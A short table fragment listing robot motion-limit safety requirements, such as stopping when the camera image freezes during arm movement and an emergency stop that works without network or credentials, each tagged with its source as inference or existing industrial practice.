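| Motion limits | The robot stops if its camera image stays frozen while the arm moves | Inference |
| Motion limits | The robot refuses a task that could outlast its certificates | Inference |
| Motion limits | An emergency stop works without the network or valid credentials | Existing practice on industrial robots |
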